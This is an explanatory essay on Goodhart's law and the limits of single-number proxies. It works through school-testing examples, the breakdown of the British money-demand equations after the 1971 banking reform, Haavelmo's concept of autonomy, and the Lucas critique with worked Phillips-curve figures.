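# Why simple proxies fail: Goodhart's law and the limits of one-variable explanations of social behaviour

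## What does it mean for one number to stand in for something complex?

Goodhart's law is the claim that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people use it for control. The British economist Charles Goodhart made the claim in a 1975 remark about monetary policy, and people now apply it to almost any setting in which an institution uses a number to guide its decisions. The law is part of a broader subject, the use of a single measurable quantity in place of something complex. Economists, statisticians, philosophers and machine-learning researchers have mostly studied how such substitutes go wrong under pressure. Social scientists have asked how much of a complicated outcome one variable, or one simple formula, can explain. Simple formulas sometimes do very well, and much of the practical interest is in knowing when they do.

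A school wants its pupils to learn. Nobody can observe learning directly, so the school sets a test and uses the score to stand in for learning.

### Goals, proxies and straight lines

The *goal*, G, is what someone cares about and usually finds hard to measure, in this case learning. The *proxy*, M, is the measurable quantity they use in its place, in this case the test score. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) uses these letters and gives each possible state of the world a true value G and a measured value M. A "regulator", meaning whoever makes the decisions, cares about G but knows too little about it to act on it, so acts only on M. Treating learning as a single number G is already a simplification, but a useful one because it reduces the question to how closely M follows G.

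Education Week (2008) gives an example from Daniel Koretz, who studies educational testing. A typical high school student knows about 11,000 root words, and a vocabulary test has room for perhaps 40. The examiner cares about those 40 words only as evidence of the student's whole vocabulary.

Suppose the examiner draws the 40 words at random from a list of 11,000. Each word on the test stands for 275 on the list, so the obvious estimate is G = 275 × M. A pupil with 30 right answers gets an estimate of 8,250 words. This is a *linear model*, in which the outcome is a constant plus a weighted sum of the inputs. With one input, the formula is G = a + bM, which is a straight line on a graph. Here a is 0 and b is 275. Using this model means assuming that one more mark represents the same number of extra known words for the weakest pupil as for the strongest.

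Real examiners choose words that some pupils know and others do not, rather than drawing words at random. A word that every pupil knows, or that none does, gives everyone the same mark and so provides no information. Because the words are not a random sample, simple arithmetic can no longer turn a mark into a vocabulary size. Someone has to test a group of pupils, measure their vocabularies thoroughly, and find the a and b whose line passes closest to the results. Statisticians call this fitting the model.

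*Correlation* is the usual measure of how closely the points lie to a straight line. It runs from −1 (all the points on a falling line) through 0 (no straight-line tendency) to 1 (all on a rising line). It depends on the group tested as well as on the test. In the earlier example of 40 random words, a pupil who knows three-quarters of the full list will get 30 right on average, but the luck of the draw will typically move the mark by two or three either way. Across a school where vocabularies have a standard deviation (roughly, the typical distance from the average) of 2,000 words, that luck hardly matters, and the correlation between score and vocabulary is a little over 0.9. In one class of similar pupils, with a standard deviation of 300 words, the same test gives a correlation of just under 0.4, because luck affects the scores more than the real differences do.

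A *one-variable summary* predicts or explains a complex outcome from a single quantity, as in "scores went up, so the children learned more." Whether it holds depends on which pupils the data came from, how they were taught, and what consequences were attached to their results. A *regime* is the period or range of conditions within which the relation between proxy and goal stays the same. Steele (1999), in *What is Goodhart's Law?*, distinguishes this dependence on conditions from the more familiar worry that a pattern might be a fluke. The regularities Steele discusses are real, but they depend heavily on the institutions operating when the data were collected.

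In another Education Week article (2008), Koretz describes how the effect of testing only a small sample of the material depends on the stakes. When the stakes are low, the small sample is no great problem, just as it isn't for a political poll. When they are high, teachers have a strong incentive to concentrate on the sampled material and neglect the rest, and scores then overstate what pupils know. This can happen even if the test matches the curriculum perfectly.

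*Distribution shift* is the broader term for any difference between the conditions in which someone learned a relation and those in which they use it. Some shifts are harmless. For example, a new intake of pupils may know more words than the old one while each mark still stands for 275 words. A shift causes trouble when it takes conditions outside the regime in which the relation holds, and the old data seldom show where that regime ends.

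### Predicting, selecting and intervening

A school can use a test score to estimate how much a pupil knows, to choose among pupils, or as a target to raise. People often switch from one use to another without noticing, because the number is the same.

A good fit to past data is the right sort of evidence that a line will predict well. If the line's estimates were within 700 words of the true figure for most of last year's pupils, and this year's pupils have had similar teaching and have similar reasons to care about the test, the estimates will probably be about as accurate this year. If the teaching or the stakes change, last year's fit is no longer good evidence of this year's accuracy.

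*Selection* means choosing among existing cases by their proxy score, without changing them. In Manheim and Garrabrant's version, the regulator picks a threshold c and admits only cases where M is at least c. A school that gives a scholarship to every pupil with 38 marks or more is selecting with c = 38. If scores and vocabulary go together at all, the scholars will normally know more words than the average pupil, so the score is useful. But the good fit was an average over all pupils, and it mostly reflects the many with middling scores. The scholarship committee needs the line to hold among the top scorers, who were rare in the past data and whose marks probably reflect more luck than usual.

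*Intervention* means acting on the system to change the proxy. If a teacher spends some weeks drilling the pupil with 30 marks on exactly the 40 words in the test, the mark goes up to 40. At 275 words a mark, the line gives a gain of 2,750 words, but the pupil has learned only ten.

If the teacher had got the class reading widely for a year, the same ten extra marks might have come with close to the full 2,750. Or the teacher could simply write a higher mark in the register, an example Manheim and Garrabrant use, and the pupil's vocabulary would not change. The proxy rises from 30 to 40 in each case, but the effect on the goal ranges from large to none. Past data on undrilled pupils show what pupils with 40 marks are usually like, but not how a pupil's vocabulary changes when someone raises their mark to 40. A closer fit or a larger sample of the same kind would not help.

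*Optimisation pressure* is how hard someone pushes the proxy, by either route. Raising the scholarship threshold from 30 to 38 increases it, as does another month of drilling.

*The Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, the joint handbook of three American education and psychology associations (AERA, APA and NCME), ties validity to a particular interpretation of scores for a particular use, so a test should not be called valid in itself. In one of its examples, a school district tests children for kindergarten readiness and screens out the low scorers. If high scorers go on to do better in kindergarten, the score is a sound predictor. But the district may still be wrong to claim that the screening is best for the children, because low scorers may be the ones who would gain most from attending. To test that claim, the district would need to know how an intervention, attending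 kindergarten, affects low scorers.

### Subset, simplified and correlated proxies

In *Against Proxy Optimization* (2026), the philosopher Sven Neth sorts proxies into three kinds according to how they relate to the goal.

A *subset proxy* measures some of the features that matter and leaves out the others. In Neth's notation, the goal is a function of n features, and the proxy is a function of only k of them, where k < n. A test of vocabulary and arithmetic, even if it measures both perfectly, is a subset proxy for learning if learning also includes being able to write an argument or wanting to read another book.

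Other proxies include every relevant feature but combine them too simply. In Neth's example, the goal is αx + βy, where α and β are the importance of the two features. Someone who doesn't know the weights might just use x + y. Suppose x is a reading mark, y is an arithmetic mark, and reading matters twice as much. A pupil with 5 for reading and 9 for arithmetic has a total of 14 and beats a classmate with 8 and 5, whose total is 13. With the correct weights, the classmate wins by 21 to 19, so the simple sum ranks the two pupils in the wrong order.

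A *correlated proxy* is a measure that tends to go together with the goal but need not contain any part of it. For example, a head teacher who wants to know how well pupils understand science might have only their vocabulary scores. Those scores may work decently for guessing who will cope with a hard science course. Trying to raise them is much riskier, because pupils can learn more words without understanding any more science.

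The same test can fit each description, depending on what someone wants from it. The 40 words are a subset of a pupil's vocabulary. If some words are far more useful than others, a plain total of right answers is too simple. If the school cares about science, the whole test is only correlated with what it wants. A subset proxy needs more measurements, a crude total needs better weights, and a correlated proxy needs some reason to think that the correlation will last. Neth's analysis mostly concerns subset proxies, because the difficulty of measuring everything that matters is a common reason for using a proxy.

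Proxies let people make decisions when the real goal is too complicated to measure, and raising a proxy may do good for quite some time, so Neth does not treat them as a mistake. *Proxy failure* occurs when pursuing the proxy stops serving the goal or harms it. Neth concentrates on the harmful case, in which continuing to maximise the proxy eventually lowers true value.

### What Goodhart, Strathern and Campbell claimed

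The best-known statements of the problem are older and less precise than any of this, and they differ in meaning, though people quote them interchangeably.

Goodhart stated his law at a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney in 1975, after several central banks had begun to base policy on measures of the money supply and had seen the old relationships break down. He said that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon ..." In a later encyclopedia entry, *Goodhart's law* (2018), he calls this a "humorous, throwaway line" based on limited observation and no deeper analysis, and says he never expected anyone to use it seriously. The entry gives two reasons why the law holds so often. People under control change their behaviour to meet the target. The authorities also want to show that they have met the target they announced, and may ignore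 manipulation when they notice it.

The version most people know comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, in *'Improving ratings'*, a 1997 article about the spread of audit in British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." McIntyre (2000) presents this as Goodhart's law restated "more succinctly and more generally", and notes that Strathern was following an earlier paper by Keith Hoskin. But the restatement also changes the subject from a relationship between two quantities to the quality of one measure. Strathern had examinations in mind. Once everyone expects students to get an upper second-class degree, that grade does little to distinguish between them.

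Donald Campbell, an American psychologist who studied how to evaluate social programmes, reached a similar conclusion. Manheim (2020), in *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, credits Campbell with noticing the problem first and Goodhart with noticing it independently. Under Campbell's law, the more people use any "quantitative social indicator" to make decisions, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures" and the more likely it is to distort the activity it was meant to track. Campbell thought achievement tests could be valuable indicators when ordinary teaching aimed at general competence, but expected them to lose that value once the scores became the aim.

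The three claims differ when applied to a school test. Under Goodhart's, the earlier relationship between scores and learning breaks down, so a mark no longer corresponds to 275 words of vocabulary. Pupils may still be learning more than before, as they would if a new policy raised scores a great deal and vocabulary a little. Under Strathern's, the score stops being a good guide to who knows what. Her sentence lacks the qualifier "tend to", and taken literally it is too strong, since a test can lose some of its accuracy as a target and still be useful. Campbell's is a matter of degree, with more use bringing more corruption, and it is the only one of the three that covers teaching: schooling itself suffers as the scores become less trustworthy. Evidence that a measure has lost accuracy is therefore enough to support Strathern's claim, but supporting Campbell's also requires evidence of damage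 to the thing measured.

Goodhart wrote of pressure for control, Strathern of targets and Campbell of decision-making, so all three were describing what happens when people act on a number. A test that nobody acts on can remain a decent guide to learning for years. People often overlook this condition and read Goodhart's law as a claim about measurement itself. The condition is missing from FORRT's *Goodhart's Law*, a glossary entry for researchers that defines the law as the observation that measuring something inherently changes behaviour, and from McIntyre's comparison of the law to Heisenberg's uncertainty principle in physics.

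The old statements also leave open why the relation fails. Manheim and Garrabrant, who think that the term "Goodhart's law" may have stretched until its meaning is unclear, separate four mechanisms:

- Regressional: choosing cases for a high score on an imperfect proxy also chooses them for the proxy's errors.
- Extremal: selection pushes into a region where the old relation between proxy and goal no longer holds.
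- Causal: the regulator's own action breaks the relation.
- Adversarial: somebody else, with different goals from the regulator's, breaks it.

Regressional and extremal effects require only selection, so they can arise in a school where no teacher or pupil has changed anything. Causal effects require the regulator to intervene, and adversarial effects require another party with its own interests, such as a teacher whose pay depends on the scores. The mechanisms often occur together, and Manheim and Garrabrant warn that they do not match what Goodhart and Campbell originally described, since neither defined the terms formally.

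## What happened to the British money equations after 1971?

Goodhart made his 1975 remark after a set of equations failed. In the late 1960s and early 1970s, economists at the Bank of England, including Goodhart, estimated how much money people and companies would hold at given levels of income and interest rates. Their equations fit past data closely, but from the end of 1971 the predictions of the one for broad money were wrong in almost every quarter.

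The goal was low inflation and steady growth in spending, and the proxy was the amount of money in the economy, which the Bank measured in more than one way. Narrow money, M1, consists mainly of cash and current accounts, which people use to make payments. Broad money, M3, adds deposit accounts and residents' other deposits with British banks.

A figure for the money stock is useful only to someone who knows how much money people want to hold. If they want to hold 10% more, then 10% more money need not lead to extra spending. In *The importance of money*, Goodhart and Crockett (1970) described two views of what happens when people have more money than they want. Keynesians expected them to buy other financial assets, so that money affected spending only through interest rates. Monetarists expected them to buy goods as well. On either view, the authorities could rely on controlling the money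 stock only if the demand for money was stable, and economists could use data to check whether it was.

### The equation and the case for trusting it

Price (1972), in *The demand for money in the United Kingdom*, set out the basic model in two steps. The first gives the amount of money people would like to hold:

M\*ₜ = a₀ + a₁Yₜ + a₂Rₜ

Here M\* is desired money, Y is income, R is an interest rate on some alternative to money, and t is the quarter. The first three are in logarithms, so the coefficients relate percentage changes. If a₁ is 1.2, a 1% rise in income eventually raises money holdings by 1.2%. Economists expected a₂ to be negative, since people give up more by holding money when the alternative offers a higher return.

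Moving wealth around costs time and trouble, so the second step has people close only a fraction b of the gap each quarter:

Mₜ − Mₜ₋₁ = b(M\*ₜ − Mₜ₋₁)

Putting the first equation into the second gives one that economists can fit to data, because desired money, which nobody can observe, drops out:

Mₜ = ba₀ + ba₁Yₜ + ba₂Rₜ + (1 − b)Mₜ₋₁

This is a linear model with three inputs: income, the interest rate and last quarter's money. Price estimated that private individuals closed about 40% of the gap in a quarter, which works out at 87% within a year, and that companies moved faster.

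The basic equations explained more than 99% of the variation in the money stock, and Price judged equations of this type accurate enough to be "a useful guide for monetary policy". One proposed use was to predict national income. Figures for money and interest rates came out months before those for income, so the Bank could work backwards from them to an early estimate. Price also wanted to use the equations to tell the authorities which combinations of money growth and interest rates they could reasonably aim for, which would work only if the relation continued to hold whatever the authorities then did.

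The same paper contained signs of trouble. When Price split income into real income and prices, one version of the M1 equation implied that a 1% rise in prices would eventually raise money holdings by 17%. Prices and real income had risen together so closely, with a correlation of 0.99, that Price could not reliably separate their effects. The equation still fitted the data well, but a close overall fit was poor evidence for the individual coefficients, which a policymaker needs.

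### Hacche's test

Price's data stopped before the banking reform of September 1971. In *The demand for money in the United Kingdom*, Hacche (1974) checked how such equations had done since the reform. Hacche fitted new equations to data from the last quarter of 1963 to the third quarter of 1971 and used them to predict the next ten quarters.

Hacche's equations included prices separately and assumed that a 1% rise in prices would eventually raise money holdings by 1%. He fitted them to quarterly changes in money, income and interest rates, which removed the upward drift in the series. Series that all drift upwards will fit one another closely even if they are barely related. The equations fitted to changes explained between 27% and 70% of the variation. When fitted to levels, they explained 71% to 98%, but their forecasts were worse, often much worse.

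The test was fairly lenient. Hacche forecast each quarter using the actual income, prices and interest rates, and the actual money stock of the quarter before, so errors could not build up. If the relationships still held, about 95% of the forecasts should have fallen within two standard errors of the outcome (the standard error is the typical size of the equation's misses).

The M3 equation predicted too little growth in nine of the ten quarters, and in eight of them it missed by more than two standard errors. The equation for companies' holdings of M3 was also too low in nine quarters, whereas random errors would have fallen on both sides. Its worst error, in the third quarter of 1973, was over 11%, more than five standard errors.

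The M1 equation did better. Only two of its ten forecasts missed by more than two standard errors, although the worse of these was out by more than three. The equation for individuals' holdings of M3 did well for six quarters but then deteriorated, and by early 1974 it was out by almost four standard errors.

### The 1971 reform

Hacche's main explanation was a change in the rules of British banking. Before 1971 the clearing banks, the big high-street banks, ran a cartel that fixed the interest they paid on deposits at 2 percentage points below the Bank of England's official rate. Official ceilings also limited how much they could lend, so they had little reason to compete for deposits. The Bank's Competition and Credit Control plan, published in May 1971 and in force by September, ended both the cartel and the ceilings. The clearing banks began to bid for large deposits at market rates and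 to issue certificates of deposit, which are tradeable receipts for money left with a bank for a fixed term.

Under the old rules, a rise in interest rates gave people a reason to hold less money. Now a company treasurer could earn the higher rate on a deposit that counted towards M3. At times large companies could even profit by borrowing from a bank and depositing the loan, because rates on big deposits had risen faster than overdraft rates. Each such deal added to M3 without the company buying anything.

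The old equations had no term for the interest paid on money itself. Hacche had tried adding one and found no significant effect in the data up to 1971. Goodhart's memoir of the reform, *Competition and Credit Control* (2014), gives the likely reason. The cartel had fixed the relations between interest rates for decades, so nobody had experience of what would happen when they moved. More data from the same years would not have shown the effect either.

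The pattern of the failures supports Hacche. M1 is close to a control group because it belonged to the same economy in the same years but contained none of the newly attractive deposits, and its equation held up best. Between the third quarter of 1971 and the first of 1974, M1 grew by about 20%, M3 by about 75% and companies' holdings of M3 by about 100%. Canada's money measures departed from past experience in a similar way after it abolished its own banking cartel in 1967.

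When Hacche refitted the old M3 equation to data running to the end of 1972, the coefficient on the previous quarter's money was slightly above 1. In the notation above that coefficient is 1 − b, so b was negative, which would mean that people were moving away from the amount of money they wanted. Adding the interest rate on certificates of deposit, from the last quarter of 1971 only, removed this implausible result. Forecasts of M3 for the next five quarters also improved a great deal, and were too low in two quarters and too high in three. But the estimated effect of income on M3 had doubled as well, so the added interest rate could not be the whole explanation. Hacche thought it "unwise to be confident in the survival of stable demand-for-money relationships" when bank regulation was changing.

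M. J. Artis and M. K. Lewis argued instead that the demand for money had not shifted, and that people were holding more money than they wanted. Hacche asked why, in that case, the excess had not appeared in M1, and why companies that supposedly held too much money were borrowing so heavily.

A more serious challenge came later from Taylor (1987), in *Financial Innovation, Inflation and the Stability of the Demand for Broad Money*, who fitted an equation for sterling M3 that included the interest rate on new high-interest cheque accounts. The equation showed no break from the 1971 reform and forecast well for the twenty quarters from 1981 to 1985. A stable relation may therefore have existed all along, and the earlier equations may have lacked a variable. But the Bank in 1971 would have had to guess which new kind of account would matter, whereas Taylor was writing after those twenty quarters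 were over, when this was much easier to see.

### Did targeting cause the break?

Goodhart gave two papers at the Sydney conference in July 1975. A Reserve Bank of Australia bibliography traces the first reference to "Goodhart's Law" to the paper on British experience, which was reprinted as *Problems of Monetary Management* (1984). That paper concerns the 1971 reform, and in it Goodhart describes the attempt to run the new system as "troublesome and at times unhappy".

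The British case is the basis for Goodhart's law, but it fits poorly with the popular version, in which a measure becomes unreliable once it is made a target. M3 became unreliable first, and the government published no money target until July 1976. *The long road to 1981* (Oliver, 2014), a history based on official papers, shows how little ministers wanted one. In November 1972 a Treasury minister warned the Chancellor against publishing targets, and early in 1973 another asked officials to play down M3 because its rapid growth was embarrassing.

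Denis Healey, Chancellor from 1974 to 1979, later wrote that the Bank and the Treasury had worked to undisclosed targets since 1973. Even targets set in 1973 would have come too late to explain why the M3 equation broke down, since it had already failed badly in all five quarters up to the end of 1972.

Goodhart's own wording, about pressure "for control purposes", is looser and fits this case somewhat better. The reform was a new way of controlling credit, and it changed how banks and their customers behaved. This is close to the Lucas critique, the argument that statistical relations change when policy changes. But nobody was targeting M3 in 1972, and the authorities broke the relation as a side effect of the reform.

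In his encyclopedia entry, *Goodhart's law*, Goodhart recalls that in most countries the relationship broke down most severely for whichever measure of money the authorities had chosen as their target. He quotes a line attributed to Gerald Bouey, governor of the Bank of Canada: "We did not leave the monetary targets; rather they left us." The dates are a problem here too, because these targets were months old at most when Goodhart spoke. According to Hotson (2010), in *British Monetary Targets, 1976 to 1987*, West Germany began publishing targets only in late 1974, and the United States, Switzerland and Canada in 1975. Central banks had also picked the measures that had fitted best until then, and a measure chosen that way will tend to fit less well afterwards even if nobody acts on it.

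The "corset", which the authorities introduced at the end of 1973 after two years of very fast money growth, is a better British example of pressure on the measure itself. Three internal Bank papers in 1969, one of them Goodhart's, had advised keeping some power to stop banks bidding for deposits if the ceilings and the cartel both ended, but the reform went ahead without it. The corset, which Goodhart helped to design, penalised banks whose interest-bearing deposits grew too quickly. Banks and borrowers could get round it by arranging credit in forms that did not count as bank deposits, which held down the measured money stock more than it held down credit.

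### The targets of 1976 to 1987

In July 1976, during a sterling crisis, Healey announced that M3 should grow by about 12% over the financial year. Oliver considers this more of a forecast than a target, but financial markets came to treat it as one. In December, as Britain negotiated a loan from the International Monetary Fund, Healey gave a range of 9 to 13% for growth in sterling M3, which excludes foreign-currency deposits.

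Hotson, who worked at the Bank as a junior economist, reports that an internal note of 1977 found no simple equation for M3, and stresses that the targets never rested on one. Officials tracked sterling M3 by adding up its sources, such as government borrowing and bank lending. The purpose of a public target was largely political, to reassure markets and restrain government spending. The Bank still had a reasonably stable equation for M1, which its economists published in *A transactions demand for money* (1978). In November 1977 it had proposed adding an M1 target to the existing one, but a senior Treasury official objected that this would give the Bank more say over interest rates.

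Margaret Thatcher's government, elected in 1979, made sterling M3 the centre of its economic policy and in 1980 set targets for several years ahead. The target for February 1980 to April 1981 was growth of 7 to 11%, but sterling M3 grew by 19.1%. Government borrowing had overshot, and the authorities had abolished the corset in June 1980, so business that had moved outside the banks returned and raised the figures.

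Monetarists had argued that such growth would lead to inflation after a delay. But the economy was in a steep recession, the pound was strong and M1 was growing slowly, all signs of tight policy. Policymakers were puzzled when inflation did not surge. The government cut interest rates in July and November 1980, although its chosen measure implied that rates should rise. By the 1981 Budget, ministers had agreed to consider narrow money, real interest rates and the exchange rate as well.

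This episode fits the slogan more closely, since sterling M3 was by then a target and had stopped being a good guide to inflation. But as in 1971, the failure coincided with a change in bank regulation, so we cannot separate the effects of targeting and deregulation from the British record. Hotson recalls that the changes of the early 1980s also upset the forecasts of a new and more elaborate money model at the Bank, whose staff had kept "a touching faith" in better statistical techniques.

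In 1987, the government stopped publishing money targets and instead began keeping the pound in line with the Deutschmark. That policy did not last either, and from 1992 Britain targeted inflation itself (Batini and Nelson, 2005, *The U.K.'s Rocky Road to Stability*).

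## Why do statistical relationships change when someone acts on them?

The British money equations failed when the banking rules around them changed. The Norwegian economist Trygve Haavelmo had already given a general explanation for such failures in *The Probability Approach in Econometrics* (1944). He imagined someone testing a car on a flat, dry road and recording its top speed at each position of the accelerator pedal. The record might be accurate enough to use for driving at any chosen speed. But it would not show how the car works, and it could fail as soon as any working part changed.

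The pedal relation lacks what Haavelmo called *autonomy*. It holds only while many other relations also hold, some of them temporary. If someone hitches a trailer to the car, the same pedal position gives a lower speed. The laws of friction and thermodynamics apply with or without the trailer, so they are highly autonomous. Economists now call a relation *structural* if it stays the same when policy or surroundings change. Haavelmo treated this as a matter of degree, with a relation being more autonomous if it would survive a wider range of changes. Calling a relation structural therefore means little unless one also says which changes it would survive.

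A relation with little autonomy can still last for decades if nothing it depends on changes. Past data may not reveal this dependence, because a factor with a large potential influence has no visible effect while it stays constant. Interest on British bank deposits was such a factor under the cartel. Haavelmo thought this was often the economist's greatest difficulty. The data look simpler than the theory, so economists discard the parts that would have explained the later break.

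### Observing and intervening

Haavelmo also gave an example from banking in which a relation fits the data perfectly but is still misleading about policy. In the model, a higher interest rate discourages borrowing and encourages saving, which holds prices down. But when firms borrow more than households save, prices rise, and the banks habitually start raising their rates to protect their reserves.

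Suppose excess borrowing pushes prices up by 2% a year and leads banks to raise interest rates by one percentage point a year, and that twice the excess doubles both. In the record, each one-point rise in interest rates would accompany a 2% rise in prices. A government that wanted higher prices might then order banks to raise rates, but prices would end up lower than they would have been without the order. The observed relationship depended on banks raising rates in response to excess borrowing, and the order replaced that practice.

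In the computer scientist Judea Pearl's notation, the record shows E(P | R = 6), the average price level in cases where the rate happened to be 6%. The government needs to know E(P | do(R = 6)), the average price level if someone sets the rate to 6%. In a post on the forum LessWrong, written for the research group Convergence Analysis, Mateusz describes intervening as taking control of a variable's value and ignoring the value its usual causes would have given it.

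Haavelmo thought that identifying which relations would survive a change of policy required knowing how banks and borrowers behave. He called the construction of these autonomous relations "an art".

### Where the regulator acts

Manheim and Garrabrant divide their causal category into three cases, by the point at which the regulator acts.

The regulator may act on a shared cause of the proxy and the goal. Adapting their example, suppose a school cares about the final exam and uses a mock exam as its proxy. Marks on both depend on exam technique, which varies between pupils with a standard deviation of 10 marks. Everything else that affects a mark has a standard deviation of 5 and is unrelated between the two exams. The correlation between the two marks is 10² / (10² + 5²) = 0.8. If a course in technique helps the weaker pupils catch up and halves the differences in technique, the correlation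 falls to 5² / (5² + 5²) = 0.5. If everyone ends up with the same excellent technique, it falls to zero.

In this case pupils do better in the final exam, which was the goal. But the mock exam is now a worse guide to who needs help, and the school has used up the main reason better mock marks went with better final marks. Manheim and Garrabrant warn that trying to raise the same proxy further can therefore achieve less, or even be counterproductive.

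In the second case, the regulator acts on a step between the goal and the proxy. For example, a doctor wants patients to recover from an infection that causes fever, which raises the thermometer reading. A drug that brings every patient's temperature down to normal makes all the readings look good, but the infection may be as bad as before, and the readings no longer help to show who is still infected. This mistake is easy to make because the drug really does lower the patients' temperature.

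The regulator can also change the proxy directly without changing the goal, as when a nurse dips the thermometer in cold water. The readings are useless if the nurse does this for every patient, and less useful if the nurse does it for only a few.

In all these cases the correlation weakens or disappears, but only in the first does the goal necessarily improve. A weaker correlation is therefore poor evidence that an intervention has failed. Some interventions also leave the relation intact. If the doctor gives an antibiotic that works, the infection clears, the fever goes and the thermometer reading falls, through the same causal chain that made the reading informative.

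Manheim and Garrabrant say that causal Goodhart can happen without a mistake. In their example, a planner uses measured wind speeds to decide where to build windmills. The windmills slow the wind, and enough of them will make the old measurements wrong, even if the planner fully understood this effect. Mateusz claims that all Goodhart problems come from misunderstanding causal relationships. Much of the disagreement is about definitions. Manheim and Garrabrant count any collapse of the statistical relation that comes from optimising. Mateusz counts a failure only when the result disappoints and the planner, on learning why, would have chosen differently. If the planner allowed for the slower wind and built the right number of windmills, the old relation would still collapse, so Manheim and Garrabrant would count the case but Mateusz would not.

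### Lucas's argument

People adjust their behaviour to what they expect a government to do, whereas the parts of a car work the same way whether or not the driver is about to brake. The American economist Robert Lucas based *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976) on this point, and economists call the argument the Lucas critique. Lucas credited earlier economists with most of the criticisms.

The target was the way governments used large forecasting models. These models had the general form

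yₜ₊₁ = F(yₜ, xₜ, θ, εₜ)

where y is the state of the economy, x is policy, ε is a random shock and θ is a set of coefficients. Economists estimated θ from past data, fed in alternative policies and compared the results. The comparison makes sense only if θ stays the same whichever policy they feed in.

Lucas's first premise is that the equations in such a model summarise people's decision rules, such as how much of an extra pound a household spends. His second is that the best rule depends on what people expect, including from policy. For example, a household will spend less of an extra £1,000 this year if the payment is a one-off than if it will arrive every year. So a change in policy, once people understand it, changes their decision rules and therefore the model's coefficients. To reflect this, Lucas replaced the fixed coefficients θ with θ(λ), where λ describes the policy rule.

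The premises imply that the relationship will change, but not by how much. Lucas calculated the size of the change for one case, the investment tax credit, through which a government refunds part of the cost of new equipment. Robert Hall and Dale Jorgenson had estimated how tax changes affect investment by treating each change as permanent. But governments often use such credits to raise investment during a slump, and this works best if firms expect the credit to end, because they then hurry to buy while equipment is cheaper. With a cost of capital of 14% a year and depreciation of 15%, Lucas found that frequent, short-lived credits would have about seven times the effect of a permanent one. If the credit was absent for five years on average and then available for one, the ratio was about 4.5. These figures assume that firms adjust fully within a year, and Lucas expected a more realistic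 delay to reduce them somewhat.

Lucas granted that the big models were good at short-term forecasting and would get better. Forecasters kept the forecasts accurate by re-estimating the equations often and adjusting the constants after a run of errors. This works when the coefficients drift slowly, but it provides no evidence about what a new policy would do. Lucas thought economists had some chance of predicting how people would respond if the government followed a stable rule that people understood, but much less chance if it made a series of unexplained decisions.

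### The Phillips curve in numbers

Lucas's best-known application was to the Phillips curve, the tendency for unemployment to be low when inflation is high. The curve is named after A. W. Phillips, whose 1958 study covered British wages and unemployment from 1861 to 1957. Many economists came to believe that a government could choose to accept more inflation in exchange for more jobs. *The Lucas Critique Revisited* (2013), an economics blog post, traces Lucas's motivation to an objection by Milton Friedman and Edmund Phelps, who had argued that inflation lowers unemployment only while it is higher than people expect.

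Suppose that the true relation is

u = 5 − 0.5(π − πᵉ)

where u is the unemployment rate, π is inflation and πᵉ is the inflation people expect, all in per cent. For many years inflation has varied unpredictably around 2%, so people expect 2%. In a year with 4% inflation, unemployment is 4%, and in a year with none it is 6%. An economist who fits a line to these years gets u = 6 − 0.5π, with no errors at all.

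According to this line, permanent inflation of 6% would bring permanent unemployment of 3%. The government tries it. If people's expectations close half the gap to actual inflation each year, the results are:

| Year | Inflation | Expected inflation | Unemployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 2% | 2% | 5% |
| 1 | 6% | 2% | 3% |
| 2 | 6% | 4% | 4% |
| 3 | 6% | 5% | 4.5% |
| 4 | 6% | 5.5% | 4.75% |
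| Eventually | 6% | 6% | 5% |

The policy works as forecast in the first year, which makes the mistake hard to spot. Unemployment then drifts back to 5%, while inflation stays at 6%. To hold unemployment at 3%, the government would have to keep raising inflation. If it instead returns inflation to 2% once people expect 6%, unemployment rises to 7% for a year. An economist who fits a new line to data from the 6% regime will get u = 8 − 0.5π. The constant has changed from 6 to 8, although the equation that includes expectations has stayed the same.

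Adding last year's inflation to the fitted equation looks like a remedy, but Lucas showed that it can fail too. Suppose that under the old policy about half of any rise in inflation lasted into the next year, so that people sensibly expected 1% plus half of last year's rate. Putting this into the true relation gives

uₜ = 5.5 − 0.5πₜ + 0.25πₜ₋₁

This equation would also fit perfectly. With inflation at 6% every year, it implies unemployment of 4%, but the true figure is 5% once people have learned the new rate. Economists had used most of the major forecasting models to test Friedman and Phelps's claim, and every result had contradicted it. Lucas considered these tests irrelevant, because a simulation with fixed coefficients will show a lasting trade-off even where none exists.

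Lucas's own model implies that the slope can change as well. Producers see the price of what they sell, but cannot tell at once whether it has risen because their product is in demand or because all prices are rising. They produce more only to the extent that they attribute the rise to demand for their product. Their response to a general price surprise is proportional to τ² / (σ² + τ²), where τ² is the variance of relative prices and σ² is the variance of unexpected changes in the general price level. A government that uses surprises more often raises σ², which reduces the effect of each surprise on output. If the two variances are equal, the fraction is 1/2. If erratic policy triples σ², the fraction falls to 1/4, and the same surprise raises output by half as much as before.

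Lucas thought events were already confirming this. The fitted Phillips curves had roughly forecast the start of the early-1970s inflation but missed the unfavourable shift in the curve that followed.

### Do the coefficients really change?

Ericsson and Irons (1995), in *The Lucas Critique in Practice*, reviewed all the articles in the Social Science Citation Index that cited Lucas's paper. They found virtually no evidence for the critique, and numerous studies that refuted it for particular economic relations.

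The refutations used tests of what econometricians call super exogeneity, which Carlo Favero and David Hendry had already reviewed in *Testing the Lucas Critique* (1992). The economist first looks for a clear change in the behaviour of an input, such as a new pattern of interest rates after a change of policy, and then checks whether the coefficients of the equation that uses this input changed at the same time. If the coefficients did not change, the critique did not apply to that equation over that period. Ericsson and Irons's worked example is British money demand, which is surprising given what happened after 1971, although Taylor's equation for broad money had also remained stable through the reform.

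These results count against the strong reading of Lucas, that any policy change ruins any fitted equation. People may look ahead less than the theory assumes, or most policy changes may be too small to affect their habits much. Lucas's followers had tried to solve the problem by building models in which people look ahead and choose the best course, which they hoped would be more stable when policy changed. Estrella and Fuhrer (1999) found that some of these models were less stable than older ones that used only past values and fitted the data better, so a model that includes expectations may still describe them badly.

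A finding that a relationship is stable is informative only if the test would have detected a change. Lubik and Surico (2006), in *The Lucas Critique and the Stability of Empirical Models*, checked this using artificial data from a model of the American economy. Partway through, they made the central bank respond much more strongly to inflation, as the Federal Reserve did around 1980. The coefficients of a simple backward-looking model changed, as they should have, but the standard tests often failed to detect it. These tests assume that the random errors are equally large before and after the change. In the artificial data, as in the United States, the economy fluctuated less under the new policy, so the errors shrank.

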